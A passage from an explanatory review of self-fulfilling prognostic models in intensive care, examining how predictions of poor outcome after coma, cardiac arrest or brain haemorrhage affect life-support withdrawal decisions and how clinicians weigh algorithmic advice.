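| Share of deaths with unreactive pupils | 70 of 110 (64%) | 95 of 135 (70%) |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Twenty-five more people have died, and a hospital that monitored only the AUC after deployment would conclude that the model had improved.

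Acting on the model's predictions could have made them look accurate even if they had been poor to begin with. If someone had programmed the model backwards, so that it gave the worse prediction to patients with reacting pupils, its AUC would have been 0.35, which is worse than guessing. If doctors had then followed it and survival among those patients had fallen from 60% to 5%, its AUC would have risen to 0.72.

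Calibration is a clearer warning sign here, since the original model predicted 30% survival for patients with unreactive pupils and only 5% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that was well calibrated on the old data stays well calibrated only if doctors' decisions do not change, or change only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. A model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has therefore made no difference to outcomes.

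The usual fix for poor calibration is to refit the model to recent data, which would make this problem permanent. The refitted model would predict 5% survival for patients with unreactive pupils, doctors would keep withholding treatment, and about 5% of these patients would survive. The model would have good calibration and an AUC of 0.81, and the new data would not show that 30% of these patients used to survive.

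A useful model can also look worse after doctors adopt it. Suppose doctors had responded to the original prediction by giving patients with unreactive pupils an extra treatment that raised their survival from 30% to 50%. The AUC would have dropped from 0.65 to 0.55. A hospital might then abandon a model that was helping doctors save 20 more of every 100 such patients.

The proof applies less directly to a real ICU. Most models use many facts about a patient, and doctors were already limiting treatment for some patients before they had any model. Doctors also talk to families instead of just following a threshold. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these complications to later work. In their simulations of the simple case, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects, sometimes with a rise in AUC of more than 0.1. They show that a good AUC after deployment cannot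 rule out harm, but they do not estimate how often such harm occurs.

"Harmful" also has a narrow meaning here. If the outcome is survival, a patient who would have refused to live in a nursing home counts as harmed when her doctors stop treatment at her daughter's request.

### Would the patients who died have recovered?

Once treatment has stopped and the patient has died, nobody can observe whether she would have recovered. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) call this problem label indeterminacy, where a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes in several ways, but each relies on assumptions that are unverifiable or known to be false, so there is no principled reason to prefer one.

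Elmer and colleagues asked 38 specialists from several countries to review the deaths of 1,431 patients who had been comatose after a cardiac arrest. The patients had died at one American medical centre between 2010 and 2022. The specialists met by video in groups of three or four to go through each patient's history, brain scans and EEG, and could ask for more details from the record. Each then estimated privately how likely the patient would have been to wake and leave hospital alive if treatment had continued. The work took more than 1,000 hours of the specialists' time.

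The main finding was that in 63.8% of the deaths, at least one specialist put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. This figure depends heavily on the 1% threshold and on using the most optimistic specialist's estimate in each group.

| Chance of recovery | At least one specialist thought it was this high | All specialists thought it was this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 deaths (63.8%) | 227 deaths (15.9%) |
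| 5% or more | 443 deaths (31.0%) | 70 deaths (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 deaths (14.2%) | 18 deaths (1.3%) |

In 518 deaths (36.2%), all the specialists put the chance of recovery below 1%. So most of these patients probably would not have recovered, though a minority may have had a chance that many families would have wanted to take. Recovery included leaving hospital conscious but dependent on others.

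Of the patients who died, 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, with no recorded withdrawal of treatment. The paper's abstract still describes all of the deaths as following a withdrawal. Elmer and colleagues included the 564 because doctors may have decided, without recording it, not to offer a treatment such as dialysis.

The estimates are also only opinions. The specialists knew that the patients had died, and they had gained their expertise in hospitals where mistaken predictions go undetected when treatment is withdrawn. Those who worked at the centre gave lower estimates than outsiders. To test the specialists, Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had in fact recovered and concealed the outcome. The typical estimate for these patients was above 50%, and none was below the 25–50% band. This shows that specialists can recognise a patient with a good chance of recovery,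 but not whether they can tell a 1% chance from a 5% one, which is what matters for most of the patients who died.

The timing of the decisions is another concern, because some patients may have died before they had time to show that they could wake. Half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis took place within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, and a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake. However, the specialists were more pessimistic about patients who had died within 72 hours, so many of the early deaths may have been among patients with the worst injuries.

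Without the specialists' opinions, we can learn very little from the data. About 26% of the comatose patients in the study had a good outcome. The figure would have been 86% if every patient whose outcome was uncertain had recovered.

Researchers can also compare patients who died after treatment was withdrawn with similar patients who stayed on it. TRACK-TBI, a large American study of head injuries, matched patients who had seemed about equally likely to have treatment withdrawn. Some of those who stayed on treatment regained at least partial independence within six months. This evidence comes from real outcomes, but matching can account only for recorded facts. A doctor may have continued treatment because of a small movement that never reached the database, and a patient who moved probably had a better chance than the matched patient who died.

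*Outcome in Patients with Isolated Moderate to Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* reports that survivors generally functioned well and that the vast majority of deaths in hospital followed withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment. The patients who died were older and more badly injured than the survivors, so the survivors' outcomes don't show how well those patients would have done if treatment had continued.

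### Models that agree on the AUC and disagree about patients

Label indeterminacy also affects any model that learns from these records. Schoeffer and colleagues had data on 2,676 patients after cardiac arrest, and doctors had withdrawn treatment from 1,650 of them (61.7%). They built ten models that differed only in how they handled the missing outcomes. Some used only hospital records, while others used the specialists' estimates from Elmer's review. The table shows five of the ten. Its last column gives the share of patients who died after withdrawal and whom each model gave a 1% or lower chance of recovery. Doctors often use that threshold when deciding whether to continue treatment.

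| How the model handled patients who died after withdrawal | AUC for patients with known outcomes | Share given a chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Left them out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Assumed that none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copied the outcome of the most similar patient who stayed on treatment | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Used the most optimistic of three specialists | 0.926 | 0.6% |
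| Included only those whom all three specialists put at 1% or less | 0.924 | 43.9% |

The models' AUCs are practically identical because researchers can calculate them only for patients whose outcomes they know. But the choice of method greatly changed the predictions for patients who died after treatment was withdrawn. A doctor using the 1% threshold would stop treatment for more than half of these patients with one model and for almost none with another.

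Which model was more optimistic depended on the patient. For one patient, the model based on the most optimistic specialist predicted a chance of recovery above 70%, while the model that copied the most similar patient predicted less than 5%. For another patient, the order was reversed. For 323 patients (19.6%), at least one model predicted a chance of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%.

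Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, published in August, took this further. Their data covered 2,497 cardiac arrest patients, 1,429 of whom had unknowable outcomes because of withdrawal, organ failure or another arrest. They trained neural networks on the known outcomes and, to varying degrees, pulled the predictions for the other patients towards the specialists' average estimates. (The more strongly adjusted networks also gave extra weight to patients with known poor outcomes.)

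They measured the accuracy of the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted chance of recovery and the outcome, counted as 1 for recovery and 0 for no recovery. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave everybody a 50% chance would score 0.25.

| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from specialists' estimates, unknowable outcomes |
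|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
| Moderate adjustment towards specialists | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 percentage points |
| Strong adjustment towards specialists | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 percentage points |

The model trained only on known outcomes gave the other patients much higher chances of recovery than the specialists did. This is unsurprising, because 68% of the patients with known outcomes (726 of 1,068) had recovered, an unusually high proportion. If the specialists were roughly right, a family that relied on this model would often get an estimate that was far too high.

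The strongly adjusted model was too pessimistic instead. It pushed nearly all predictions towards a very low chance of recovery, including those for patients who had recovered. Its Brier score for known outcomes was much worse than predicting 50% for everyone would have given, but its AUC was still the highest of the three.

Many medical studies count every patient who died after withdrawal of treatment as someone who could not have recovered. Shen and colleagues argue that a model trained this way largely learns when doctors stopped treatment rather than who could recover. When they tried this with a widely used machine-learning method, the average gap from the specialists' estimates shrank from 41 percentage points to 14, but the Brier score for known outcomes worsened from 0.120 to 0.193. The smaller gap does not prove that predictions became more accurate for the patients who died, because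 the specialists may have been wrong.

Leaving out the patients whose outcomes can't be known tends to make a model's estimates too optimistic, and counting them all as failures tends to make the estimates too pessimistic. A doctor treating the woman in a coma whose estimate is 6% would need to know which of these the designers did, because another model with the same AUC might have given her less than 1% or more than 10%.

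The three studies of cardiac arrest used largely the same patients from one medical centre, and the same panel of specialists, so they do not independently confirm one another.

### Evidence that poor predictions are often right

Some predictions of death are correct whatever doctors do. If a patient's brain is so severely damaged that she could never wake, stopping the ventilator changes when and how she dies but does not make the prediction come true. Elmer's specialists all put the chance of recovery below 1% for 518 of the patients who died, and many of them probably had damage this severe. Whether a prediction helped to cause a death depends on what would have happened with continued treatment, and patients with such damage would probably have died or remained permanently unconscious.

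A self-fulfilling prediction can also lead to a decision that is right for the patient. If the woman in the coma has a 6% chance of waking, withdrawing treatment reduces that chance to zero. Her daughter may still choose withdrawal, because her mother would not have wanted weeks of intensive care for a small chance of a severely disabled life. Elmer and colleagues accept that surrogates can properly make this choice even when recovery is possible, but they worry that doctors cannot give surrogates a reliable estimate to base it on.

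The best way to find out whether bad test results are reliable is to study patients who have them and stay on treatment. In some countries, the law prohibits withdrawing life-sustaining treatment or doctors and families avoid it, so a patient wrongly expected to do badly still has a chance to recover. Elmer and colleagues cite Italian and Korean studies from such settings, and the title of one states that scans and electrical tests "accurately predict poor neurological outcome within 24 hours". These studies can show how often similar patients recover, but not what would have happened to a particular patient who died after withdrawal elsewhere. Elmer and colleagues caution that doctors in these places may still treat a patient less intensively when they expect her to do badly, in which case the prediction could still contribute to the outcome, though less strongly.

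In *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation*, Doerrfuss, Kowski and colleagues (2021) report similarly reassuring findings from their hospital, the Charité in Berlin. Some patients there stayed on treatment after a cardiac arrest despite poor test results, and left hospital in a coma or awake but unresponsive. The researchers found no unexpected late recoveries in the hospital's long-term follow-up of these patients, and conclude that their way of predicting outcomes was unlikely to be self-fulfilling.

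This is good evidence for a cautious approach but weaker evidence about a hasty one. The Berlin doctors combined several kinds of test and in most cases observed the patient for at least seven days before withdrawing treatment, whereas half of the withdrawals in Elmer's study came within 76 hours. The number of patients also matters. If 50 patients stayed on treatment and none recovered, the true recovery rate could still be as high as about 6%.

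The same paper describes a patient who shows why one test is not enough. Between 5 and 14 days after cardiac arrest, doctors recorded the EEGs of 127 patients who had been off continuous sedation for at least a day. In 18 of them, the brain's electrical activity was almost flat throughout the recording, and 17 of those 18 had a poor outcome. The other, a 67-year-old woman, recovered consciousness. No patient with such a flat recording had done well in the earlier studies that Doerrfuss and colleagues cite. If her doctors had relied on the EEG alone and stopped treatment, her death would have counted as an eighteenth correct prediction. Doerrfuss and colleagues list self-fulfilling predictions as a major possible source of error, because the doctors who decided about treatment knew the EEG results.

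*Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, a study of comatose patients whose doctors followed German guidelines, cites a large study that found a false positive rate of 0% when any two kinds of test indicated a poor outcome. It also mentions isolated reports of patients who recovered within a year despite a poor prognosis, and suggests checking whether their doctors misread the original tests. This evidence makes it fairly unlikely that many patients with several clearly bad results would have recovered.

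The evidence is much less reassuring for patients whose results are unclear. In the same study, doctors limited treatment early for about a third of the patients with an indeterminate prognosis. A low false positive rate for clearly bad results doesn't apply to these patients, because their tests had not predicted a poor outcome.

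## Do predictions change what clinicians decide about life support?

A prediction can help cause a death only if somebody acts on it. The patients with the worst predictions are usually also the sickest, so researchers can isolate the effect of a prediction only by comparing similar patients whose doctors did and did not have it. Two teams studied this with real patients and published different answers in the 1990s.

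### Computed predictions for real patients

In *Does prediction of outcome alter patient management?* (Lancet, 1993), Murray, Teasdale and colleagues studied computer-based predictions for patients with head injuries. When doctors had the predictions, they used certain treatments more often for patients with a good predicted outcome and less often for patients with a poor one.

This is closer to withholding treatment than to withdrawing it. We also can't tell from it whether the patients were better off. If the predictions were right, doctors spared some patients treatment that could not help them, but if they were too pessimistic, some patients missed treatment they needed.

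The other study, SUPPORT (the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments), was much larger and took place at five American teaching hospitals. Connors, Dawson and colleagues published its main results in 1995 in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*. They observed 4,301 patients over two years, then ran a two-year trial with 4,804 more. All the patients had at least one of nine life-threatening diagnoses, and 47% died within six months.

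In the observation phase, only 47% of physicians knew when their patients preferred to avoid CPR. Doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate (DNR) orders within two days of death, and 38% of the patients who died had spent at least ten days in an ICU. The researchers hoped better information would change this. Knaus, Harrell and colleagues (1995), in *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, used the same 4,301 patients to develop a model that estimates survival over 180 days.

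In the trial, the researchers randomised groups of doctors by specialty. Doctors of 2,652 patients received each patient's estimated chance of being alive on every day up to six months, the likely result of CPR, and the likely disability at two months. A trained nurse also met the patient, the family and the staff several times to find out what the patient wanted and to encourage planning. Doctors of the other 2,152 patients provided usual care.

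| Outcome | Ratio, intervention to control | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency or timing of DNR orders | 1.02 | 0.90 to 1.15 |
| Physicians' knowledge that a patient did not want CPR | 1.22 | 0.99 to 1.49 |
| Days in an ICU, on a ventilator or in a coma before death | 0.97 | 0.87 to 1.07 |
| Reported pain | 1.15 | 1.00 to 1.33 |
| Hospital resources used | 1.05 | 0.99 to 1.12 |

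A ratio of 1 means no difference. None of the five outcomes clearly improved, and pain was, if anything, slightly worse. The days-before-death outcome comes closest to measuring decisions about life support. SUPPORT was large enough that the confidence interval makes a reduction of more than about 13% in this outcome unlikely, though the trial did not specifically target withdrawal of treatment.

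Murphy, Kreling and colleagues (2000), in *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention*, conclude that the hospitals carried out the intervention "vigorously and completely", and reject the possibility that doctors hardly noticed it. On the third day, the prognostic report reached the team on time in 83% of cases. But "completely" seems overstated. The nurses averaged only 3.5 contacts with physicians per patient, compared with 7.6 with surrogates and 11.7 with other staff, and for 56% of patients, the patient's own preferences were unavailable in the first week.

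Critics offered many other explanations for the failure. Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, sorted them into 11 categories and examined ten, including that doctors could too easily ignore the nurses, that the intervention was too polite, and that it presented the information badly. They judged that none of the ten adequately explained the failure. Joanne Lynn helped run SUPPORT and co-wrote both reviews, so neither is an outside assessment.

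A simpler explanation is that doctors learned little from the predictions. A CancerNetwork commentary notes that SUPPORT physicians' own predictions of survival were, on average, quite accurate. A doctor who already expects a patient to have a 30% chance of surviving has no new reason to act when a model gives the same estimate. If the model and the doctor usually agreed, SUPPORT shows that confirming doctors' expectations changes little, and leaves open what happens when a model contradicts them.

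The predictions may also have given doctors no obvious moment to act, since a survival estimate in the notes doesn't oblige anyone to reassess treatment. SUPPORT found that prognoses often stay ambiguous until very close to death. *Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses*, a study protocol, notes that most ICUs continue aggressive treatment by default when the right course is uncertain, often without reassessing that decision.

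Several differences between the studies could explain their different results. Murray and colleagues looked at one kind of injury and at specific treatments that doctors could use more or less often. SUPPORT covered nine diagnoses, and most of its outcomes depended on long chains of decisions and conversations. SUPPORT also reported averages over all patients. If doctors do more after predictions of a good outcome and less after predictions of a poor one, as Murray and colleagues found, the two effects can cancel out in those averages. This explains the results for days in intensive care before death less well, because most of the patients who died presumably had poor predicted outcomes.

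### Doctors' own predictions

Most predictions in an ICU come from the doctor in charge. *Results from the national sepsis practice survey* summarises reports from the Level of Care Study, which found that physicians' predictions of death and recovery were strong predictors of whether doctors later withdrew mechanical ventilation. They were also predictors of DNR orders and death in the ICU.

Doctors probably act on what they expect, but a link between gloomy predictions and later withdrawal of life support doesn't prove it, because the patient's illness can lead to both. Adjusting for a severity score removes only part of this problem. Views about treatment may also influence predictions. A doctor who already thinks that treatment should stop, perhaps because the patient would hate to live with a severe disability, may give a lower chance of survival than she otherwise would.

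The sepsis survey avoids some of these difficulties by using invented patients. American critical care physicians read about a man with pneumonia and septic shock (dangerously low blood pressure caused by infection), whose APACHE II score was always 25. The researchers varied only his age, his weight and whether he had early lung cancer. For the version with the fewest problems, a 50-year-old of normal weight without cancer, the middle 90% of physicians' predictions of his risk of dying in hospital ranged from 10% to 69%.

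Doctors who predicted a higher risk of death were more likely to recommend limiting care. Each 10-percentage-point rise in predicted mortality was associated with 29% higher odds of recommending limits, after adjustment for the patient's characteristics and the disability the doctor expected. A doctor who predicted a 70% risk of death therefore had about twice the odds of recommending limits as one who predicted 40%. The doctors were reading the same facts, so differences in illness cannot explain this. But the researchers did not assign the predictions at random, and a generally pessimistic doctor may both predict death and favour limits without the prediction causing the recommendation.

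Doctors recommended some limit on treatment in only 9.1% of responses, and in 78% of those the limit was a DNR order alone, which doesn't withdraw treatment. They recommended that treatment stop being escalated or switch to comfort care in just 22 of more than 1,100 responses. Their recommendations also depended on more than expected survival. Early lung cancer raised the odds of a recommended limit almost sixfold, even between cases with the same predicted mortality and disability.

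### Higher ICH scores and more withdrawal

The ICH score for brain haemorrhage depends much less on a doctor's temperament, because two doctors who enter the same five facts get the same number. In *Association of the ICH Score With Withdrawal of Life‐Sustaining Treatment*, Massad, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a stroke registry covering 181 Florida hospitals. It contained 60,729 patients with a brain haemorrhage between 2013 and 2022, and the hospitals had recorded an ICH score for 12,426 of them.

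| ICH score | Patients | Treatment withdrawn | Withdrawn within 48 hours | Early share of all withdrawals | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 8,630 | 12.7% | 2.4% | 19% | 5.6% |
| 3–4 | 3,214 | 58.3% | 24.2% | 41% | 39.1% |
| 5–6 | 581 | 72.8% | 50.8% | 70% | 66.3% |

The registry counted any change to comfort care as a withdrawal. More than half of the patients counted this way (1,837 of 3,393) left hospital alive, many of them presumably for a hospice. This may partly explain why the in-hospital death rates were so much lower than the 30-day death rates in the original study of the score.

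Withdrawals rise steeply from the top row to the bottom, but they would do so even if every doctor in Florida ignored the score. A patient scores 5 because she is deeply unconscious with a large haemorrhage in a dangerous place, and doctors can see that without adding up points. Massad and colleagues found that the score predicted withdrawal better than any other variable they had, including age, region, insurance and race, as a good summary of severity should.

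Their adjustments for age, sex, race, other illnesses, region, insurance and type of hospital do not solve the problem, because they include no other measure of how bad the haemorrhage was. The researchers state that the study cannot establish causality. In an interview for *Ethical Considerations Involving Timing of Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Therapy* (Kusterbeck, 2025), Massad went further and said that the score carries a real risk of helping to determine the outcome. That is plausible, but the registry data can't show it.

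Doctors withdrew treatment from 27.3% of patients with a recorded score and 24.7% of patients without one. This rough comparison is weak evidence that calculating the score encourages withdrawal, because it is unknown whether treatment was withdrawn for 10.4% of the patients without a score. If the 24.7% is a share of all patients without a score, leaving out the unknown cases raises it to about 27.6%, and the difference disappears. The score could still have influenced decisions in both groups, since a doctor can work it out in her head without entering it in the registry.

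A sharper test would compare patients just above and just below the score's cut-offs. A patient gains a point on turning 80, or when the haemorrhage measures 30 mL instead of 29, although the illness is practically the same. If withdrawals of life support jumped at those cut-offs, doctors would probably be following the score. Massad and colleagues did not make this comparison. Age 80 is an imperfect cut-off because it may affect doctors' decisions for other reasons, and haemorrhage volume was often missing from the registry.

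The timing of withdrawals is more worrying. American guidelines from 2010 and 2015 advised doctors to wait until at least the second full day before limiting treatment, though the 2015 version exempted patients with existing advance directives. Yet 70% of withdrawals among patients with scores of 5 or 6 came within 48 hours. The link between high scores and early withdrawal was about as strong in 2019–2022 as in 2015–2018. Some of these patients were no doubt deteriorating quickly, and others may have had directives that the registry did not record. Even so, many doctors seem to have been confident about the outcome very early.

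That confidence may be misplaced if it comes from the score. Massad and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which far fewer patients without a DNR order in their first five days died within 30 days than the ICH score predicted. Doctors may have been more willing to keep treating patients with better prospects, but the result also fits the self-fulfilling loop.

A hospital's habits also seem to affect these decisions. Kusterbeck describes research by Ayham Alkhachroum, one of Massad's co-authors, and colleagues on 155,639 patients in an American trauma databank. They trained machine-learning models to predict whether doctors would withdraw treatment after a severe head injury. The three most important predictors were the hospital's overall withdrawal rate, the patient's age and the patient's coma score. Doctors withdrew treatment from 32,385 patients, half of them within 46.4 hours.

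Alkhachroum warns against using these models to make decisions for individual patients, because they predict what doctors are likely to do rather than what they should do. A patient at a hospital that often withdraws treatment would get a higher predicted chance of withdrawal, and a doctor could easily mistake that for evidence about the patient's brain.

May Hua, an anaesthesiologist at Columbia University, doubts that predictions have much influence. She told Kusterbeck that ICU scores routinely put a patient's risk of death at 80% to 90% without changing whether the family wants to stop life support. Her account is one doctor's experience, and it concerns families. A family that never hears the score may still hear a recommendation from a doctor who was influenced by it.

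### The same patient with and without a score

An experiment with written cases can separate the effect of a score from that of the illness's severity, because the researchers decide which doctors see the score. In *Variability in physician prognosis and recommendations after intracerebral hemorrhage*, Zahuranec, Fagerlin and colleagues (2016) ran such an experiment with 742 American neurologists and neurosurgeons. Each doctor read two cases of women with brain haemorrhages, including their symptoms, examination findings, brain scans and haemorrhage volume. The researchers varied the women's ages and the severity of their symptoms.

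Half of the doctors, chosen at random, also read a sentence giving the chance that similar patients would return to functional independence within 90 days. The number came from the FUNC score, a validated score for brain haemorrhage. The case descriptions already contained enough information to estimate the patient's chances with common scores, so any difference between the groups came from seeing the number rather than from new medical facts.

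The doctors then imagined that an uncertain family had asked for their recommendation, and chose a level of treatment from 1 (comfort care only) to 6 (full intensive treatment).

| Patient | Chance of independence shown | Odds of recommending less treatment, compared with no number |
|---|---|---|
| Woman of 76, coma score 7 | 0% | 1.61 times as high (1.12 to 2.33) |
| The two intermediate cases | 13% | No effect |
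| Woman of 63, coma score 11 | 66% | 0.62 times as high (0.43 to 0.88) |

Odds ratios can make an effect sound larger than it is. If 40 of every 100 doctors would recommend limited treatment without seeing a number, an odds ratio of 1.61 would raise that to about 52, and one of 0.62 would lower it to about 29. These are still large differences for one sentence to make, and they could determine whether a patient lives.

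This is the best evidence here that a calculated prediction can change what doctors recommend, and it is consistent with Murray's finding that predictions shift treatment in both directions. It also makes it more plausible that opposite effects partly cancelled out in SUPPORT. If Zahuranec and colleagues had averaged their four cases, the prediction might have seemed to have very little effect.

It is odd that a prediction of 13% had no effect, since most people would call that a poor chance and a doctor inclined to limit treatment could have used it as a reason. Perhaps the doctors already expected something similar, or perhaps 0% is especially persuasive because it seems to leave no doubt. If so, the most influential prediction is also among the least reliable, since a score can give 0% simply because its original study was small. Zahuranec and colleagues add that earlier treatment limits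 may have biased the existing scores for brain haemorrhage.

In each of the four cases, the doctors' estimates of the risk of death within 30 days spanned at least 80 percentage points, and their recommendations ranged from comfort care to full treatment. Recommendations varied widely even among the doctors who had seen the score. Surgeons' estimates of the risk of death were about 10 points lower than other doctors', but none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, including religion, optimism and experience, explained who recommended less treatment.

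The experiment has several weak points. Only 22% of the eligible doctors returned the survey. When the researchers reduced the six-point scale to "limited" and "full" treatment, the effect of the 66% prediction remained, but the effect of the 0% prediction became a trend that could have been due to chance. The doctors were choosing how intensively to begin treatment, and some might hesitate more before stopping a ventilator that was keeping someone alive. Each doctor saw predictions for both cases or for neither, so the results show a difference between groups but not whether any individual doctor changed her mind.

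### Having to write the prognosis down

Having to make a prediction can also affect a doctor's decision. Turnbull, Krall and colleagues (2014) tested this in *A scenario-based, randomized trial of patient values and functional prognosis*, without giving doctors any calculated score. They recruited 630 intensivists, out of 1,850 eligible, from 179 American hospitals with critical care training programmes. The doctors read case descriptions and rated how likely they were to discuss withdrawing life support in a family meeting.

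The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to three groups and told all of them what the patient wanted. In the control group's cases, the patient did not want to stay on life support without a reasonable chance of living independently. In the second group's cases, the patient wanted life support regardless of the functional outcome. The third group read the same wishes as the control group but also had to record the patient's functional prognosis before the meeting.

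According to a commentary on GeriPal, a blog about geriatrics and palliative care, the patient's values had little effect on whether doctors would discuss withdrawing life support, but the severity of the illness made a large difference. Among doctors who did not record a prognosis, the share who would probably or definitely discuss withdrawal rose from about 4% for the case with the lowest predicted mortality to between 70% and 75% for the case with the highest. Again, the effect of the prediction cannot be separated from the effect of the illness itself.

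Some doctors were randomly assigned to write down the patient's prognosis. In every case, these doctors were the most likely to plan to discuss withdrawing life support, and overall they were 49% more likely to say they would tell the family about that option. They had received no new information about the patient, so thinking about the patient's life three months later probably drew their attention to disability as well as survival.

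The patient's values had only a small effect in Turnbull's study, whereas the acceptability of future disability was among the strongest influences on doctors' choices in the Dutch experiment by Thoral and colleagues. This may be because the Dutch doctors were choosing a treatment, while Turnbull's were deciding whether to mention withdrawal of life support. A doctor may reasonably mention withdrawal to every family of a very sick patient and leave the patient's values for the conversation itself. But if a family has already explained what the patient would accept, it is strange for the doctor's plan for the meeting to stay almost the same.

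A stated intention is also weak evidence of what a doctor will do when facing a frightened family. Turnbull's team recognised this and designed a more realistic trial, described in *Effect of Documenting Prognosis on the Information Provided to ICU Proxies* (Turnbull, Hayes and colleagues, 2019). Intensivists met an actor playing a relative in a simulation centre, and the researchers tested whether those required to document the prognosis were more likely to disclose it and to offer care focused on comfort. This design measures what doctors actually say, though the patient is still imaginary.

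Getting a doctor to raise an option is different from steering the family towards it. If 49% more doctors mention withdrawal, that doesn't necessarily mean 49% more families will choose it. Some will refuse, and others will be relieved that somebody brought it up. If a patient would never have wanted months on a ventilator, failing to mention withdrawal can do as much harm as pressuring the family. Researchers can't distinguish these situations by counting conversations alone. They would also have to record what each family chose and whether the choice matched the patient's wishes.

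A prompt could influence families' decisions even if its designers meant only to start a conversation. Suppose software asks doctors to discuss goals of care whenever a patient's predicted risk of death exceeds 80%. A doctor who knows why the alert appeared may describe the patient's chances more pessimistically than she would have without it. If families then chose to withdraw life support more often, it could be because they were better informed or because their doctors had become more pessimistic. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could give one group of doctors a reminder with the prediction and another group the same reminder without it.

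### A machine-learning estimate for oncologists

In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) gave 51 American oncologists three cases each of advanced lung cancer between March and June 2023. For each case, the oncologists estimated how many months the patient would live and said whether they would recommend palliative care (treatment of symptoms and distress) and advance care planning. They then saw the same case with an unexplained survival estimate attributed to a hypothetical machine-learning algorithm, and answered again.

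The researchers randomly assigned doctors to see an absolute estimate of survival, an estimate expressed only relative to a reference point, or both. Before seeing any estimate, the doctors predicted accurately 54.9% of the time. Accuracy rose by about 27 percentage points with the absolute estimate and 33 with both forms. It rose by only 2 points with the relative estimate alone, an increase that could easily have been due to chance.

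The oncologists revised their forecasts, but their recommendations barely changed. On average, the rate of recommending advance care planning changed by 1.3% and the rate of referral to palliative care by 0.7%.

The patients were invented and had no real survival times, so Parikh and colleagues counted a prediction as accurate if it agreed with the Lung Cancer Prognostic Index, an existing score. If the hypothetical algorithm's estimates followed the same index, much of the improvement in accuracy shows only that doctors adopted those estimates, not how much weight they should give them.

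The unchanged recommendations contradict Zahuranec's results less than they might seem to. The oncologists answered each question twice within minutes, and some may have wanted to be consistent. If most of them already recommended palliative care, there was little room for an increase. Referring someone to palliative care is also a much smaller step than limiting life-sustaining treatment, because the patient can continue cancer treatment. A doctor might recommend it whether she expected the patient to live six months or twelve, while a similar change in a comatose patient's chance of waking could determine whether the ventilator stays on.

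## Do clinicians trust algorithms more than they should?

The oncologists in Parikh's experiment moved their survival estimates a long way towards an algorithm's, though nobody had explained the algorithm to them. This would have been sensible if the algorithm predicted survival better than they did. A clinician trusts a prediction too much only when she gives it more weight than its accuracy justifies. Giving it too little weight can also harm patients.

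### How much weight a prediction deserves

The physician of the woman in the coma puts her chance of waking at 20%, and the model puts it at 6%. Suppose the physician sees the 6% and thinks again. Psychologists measure how far she moves with the **weight of advice**:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight is 0 if she stays at 20% and 1 if she adopts the model's 6%. If she settles on 13%, she has moved 7 of the 14 percentage points, so the weight is 0.5.

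The right weight depends on how wrong each of them usually is. In the simplest case, neither tends to guess too high or too low, and the physician's errors are unrelated to the model's. A standard result in statistics is that the most accurate combination then gives the model's estimate a weight of

D² / (D² + M²)

where D is the typical size of the doctor's errors and M is the typical size of the model's. If the two are equally accurate, the weight is 0.5 and she should end at 13%. If her errors are usually twice as large as the model's, the weight is 0.8 and she should end at about 9%. If they are half as large, it is 0.2 and she should end at about 17%.

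So a weight of 0.4 could be too much for one doctor and too little for another. **Appropriate reliance** means giving a prediction the weight that its accuracy for this patient justifies. If the woman still has a sedative in her blood and the model has no data on sedatives, her physician should give the 6% very little weight, however well the model does with other patients.

Nobody can reliably estimate D and M for comatose patients, because withdrawal of treatment hides many of the errors. Researchers therefore study reliance indirectly. Some give clinicians identical advice under different labels and compare how much weight they give it under each label. Others deliberately give clinicians wrong advice and count how many follow it.

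### Identical advice from an algorithm and from a colleague

Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, used the first method with 283 palliative care clinicians, nearly all in the United Kingdom. About half were doctors and most of the others were nurses. Each clinician read summaries of five real patients with advanced cancer. For each patient, they estimated the chance of surviving two weeks, saw another estimate, and then gave a final answer.

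The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to two groups. They told one group that the second estimate came from PiPS-B14, a validated prognostic algorithm. In the other group, they told doctors that it came from a nurse, and everyone else that it came from a doctor. In fact, both groups received the same estimates, all from the algorithm.

The average weight of advice was 0.44 for the supposed algorithm and 0.31 for the supposed colleague. At those weights, the physician of the woman in the coma would move from 20% to about 14% on the algorithm's advice, or to about 16% on the colleague's. Doctors discounted both kinds of advice a little more than nurses did, but both professions preferred the algorithm by the same amount. People with 15 or more years in palliative care had no smaller a preference, giving the algorithm a weight of 0.44 and the colleague 0.27.

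This is good evidence that clinicians give more weight to an algorithm's advice than to that of a colleague from another profession, but not that they give it too much. The algorithm group had heard that PiPS-B14 was about as accurate as a doctor or a nurse. A clinician who believed this, and who thought their own errors were unrelated to the algorithm's, should have given it a weight of about 0.5. By that rough standard, the clinicians slightly underused the algorithm and underused their colleagues more. The weights also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some clinicians must have nearly ignored the algorithm while others nearly copied it.

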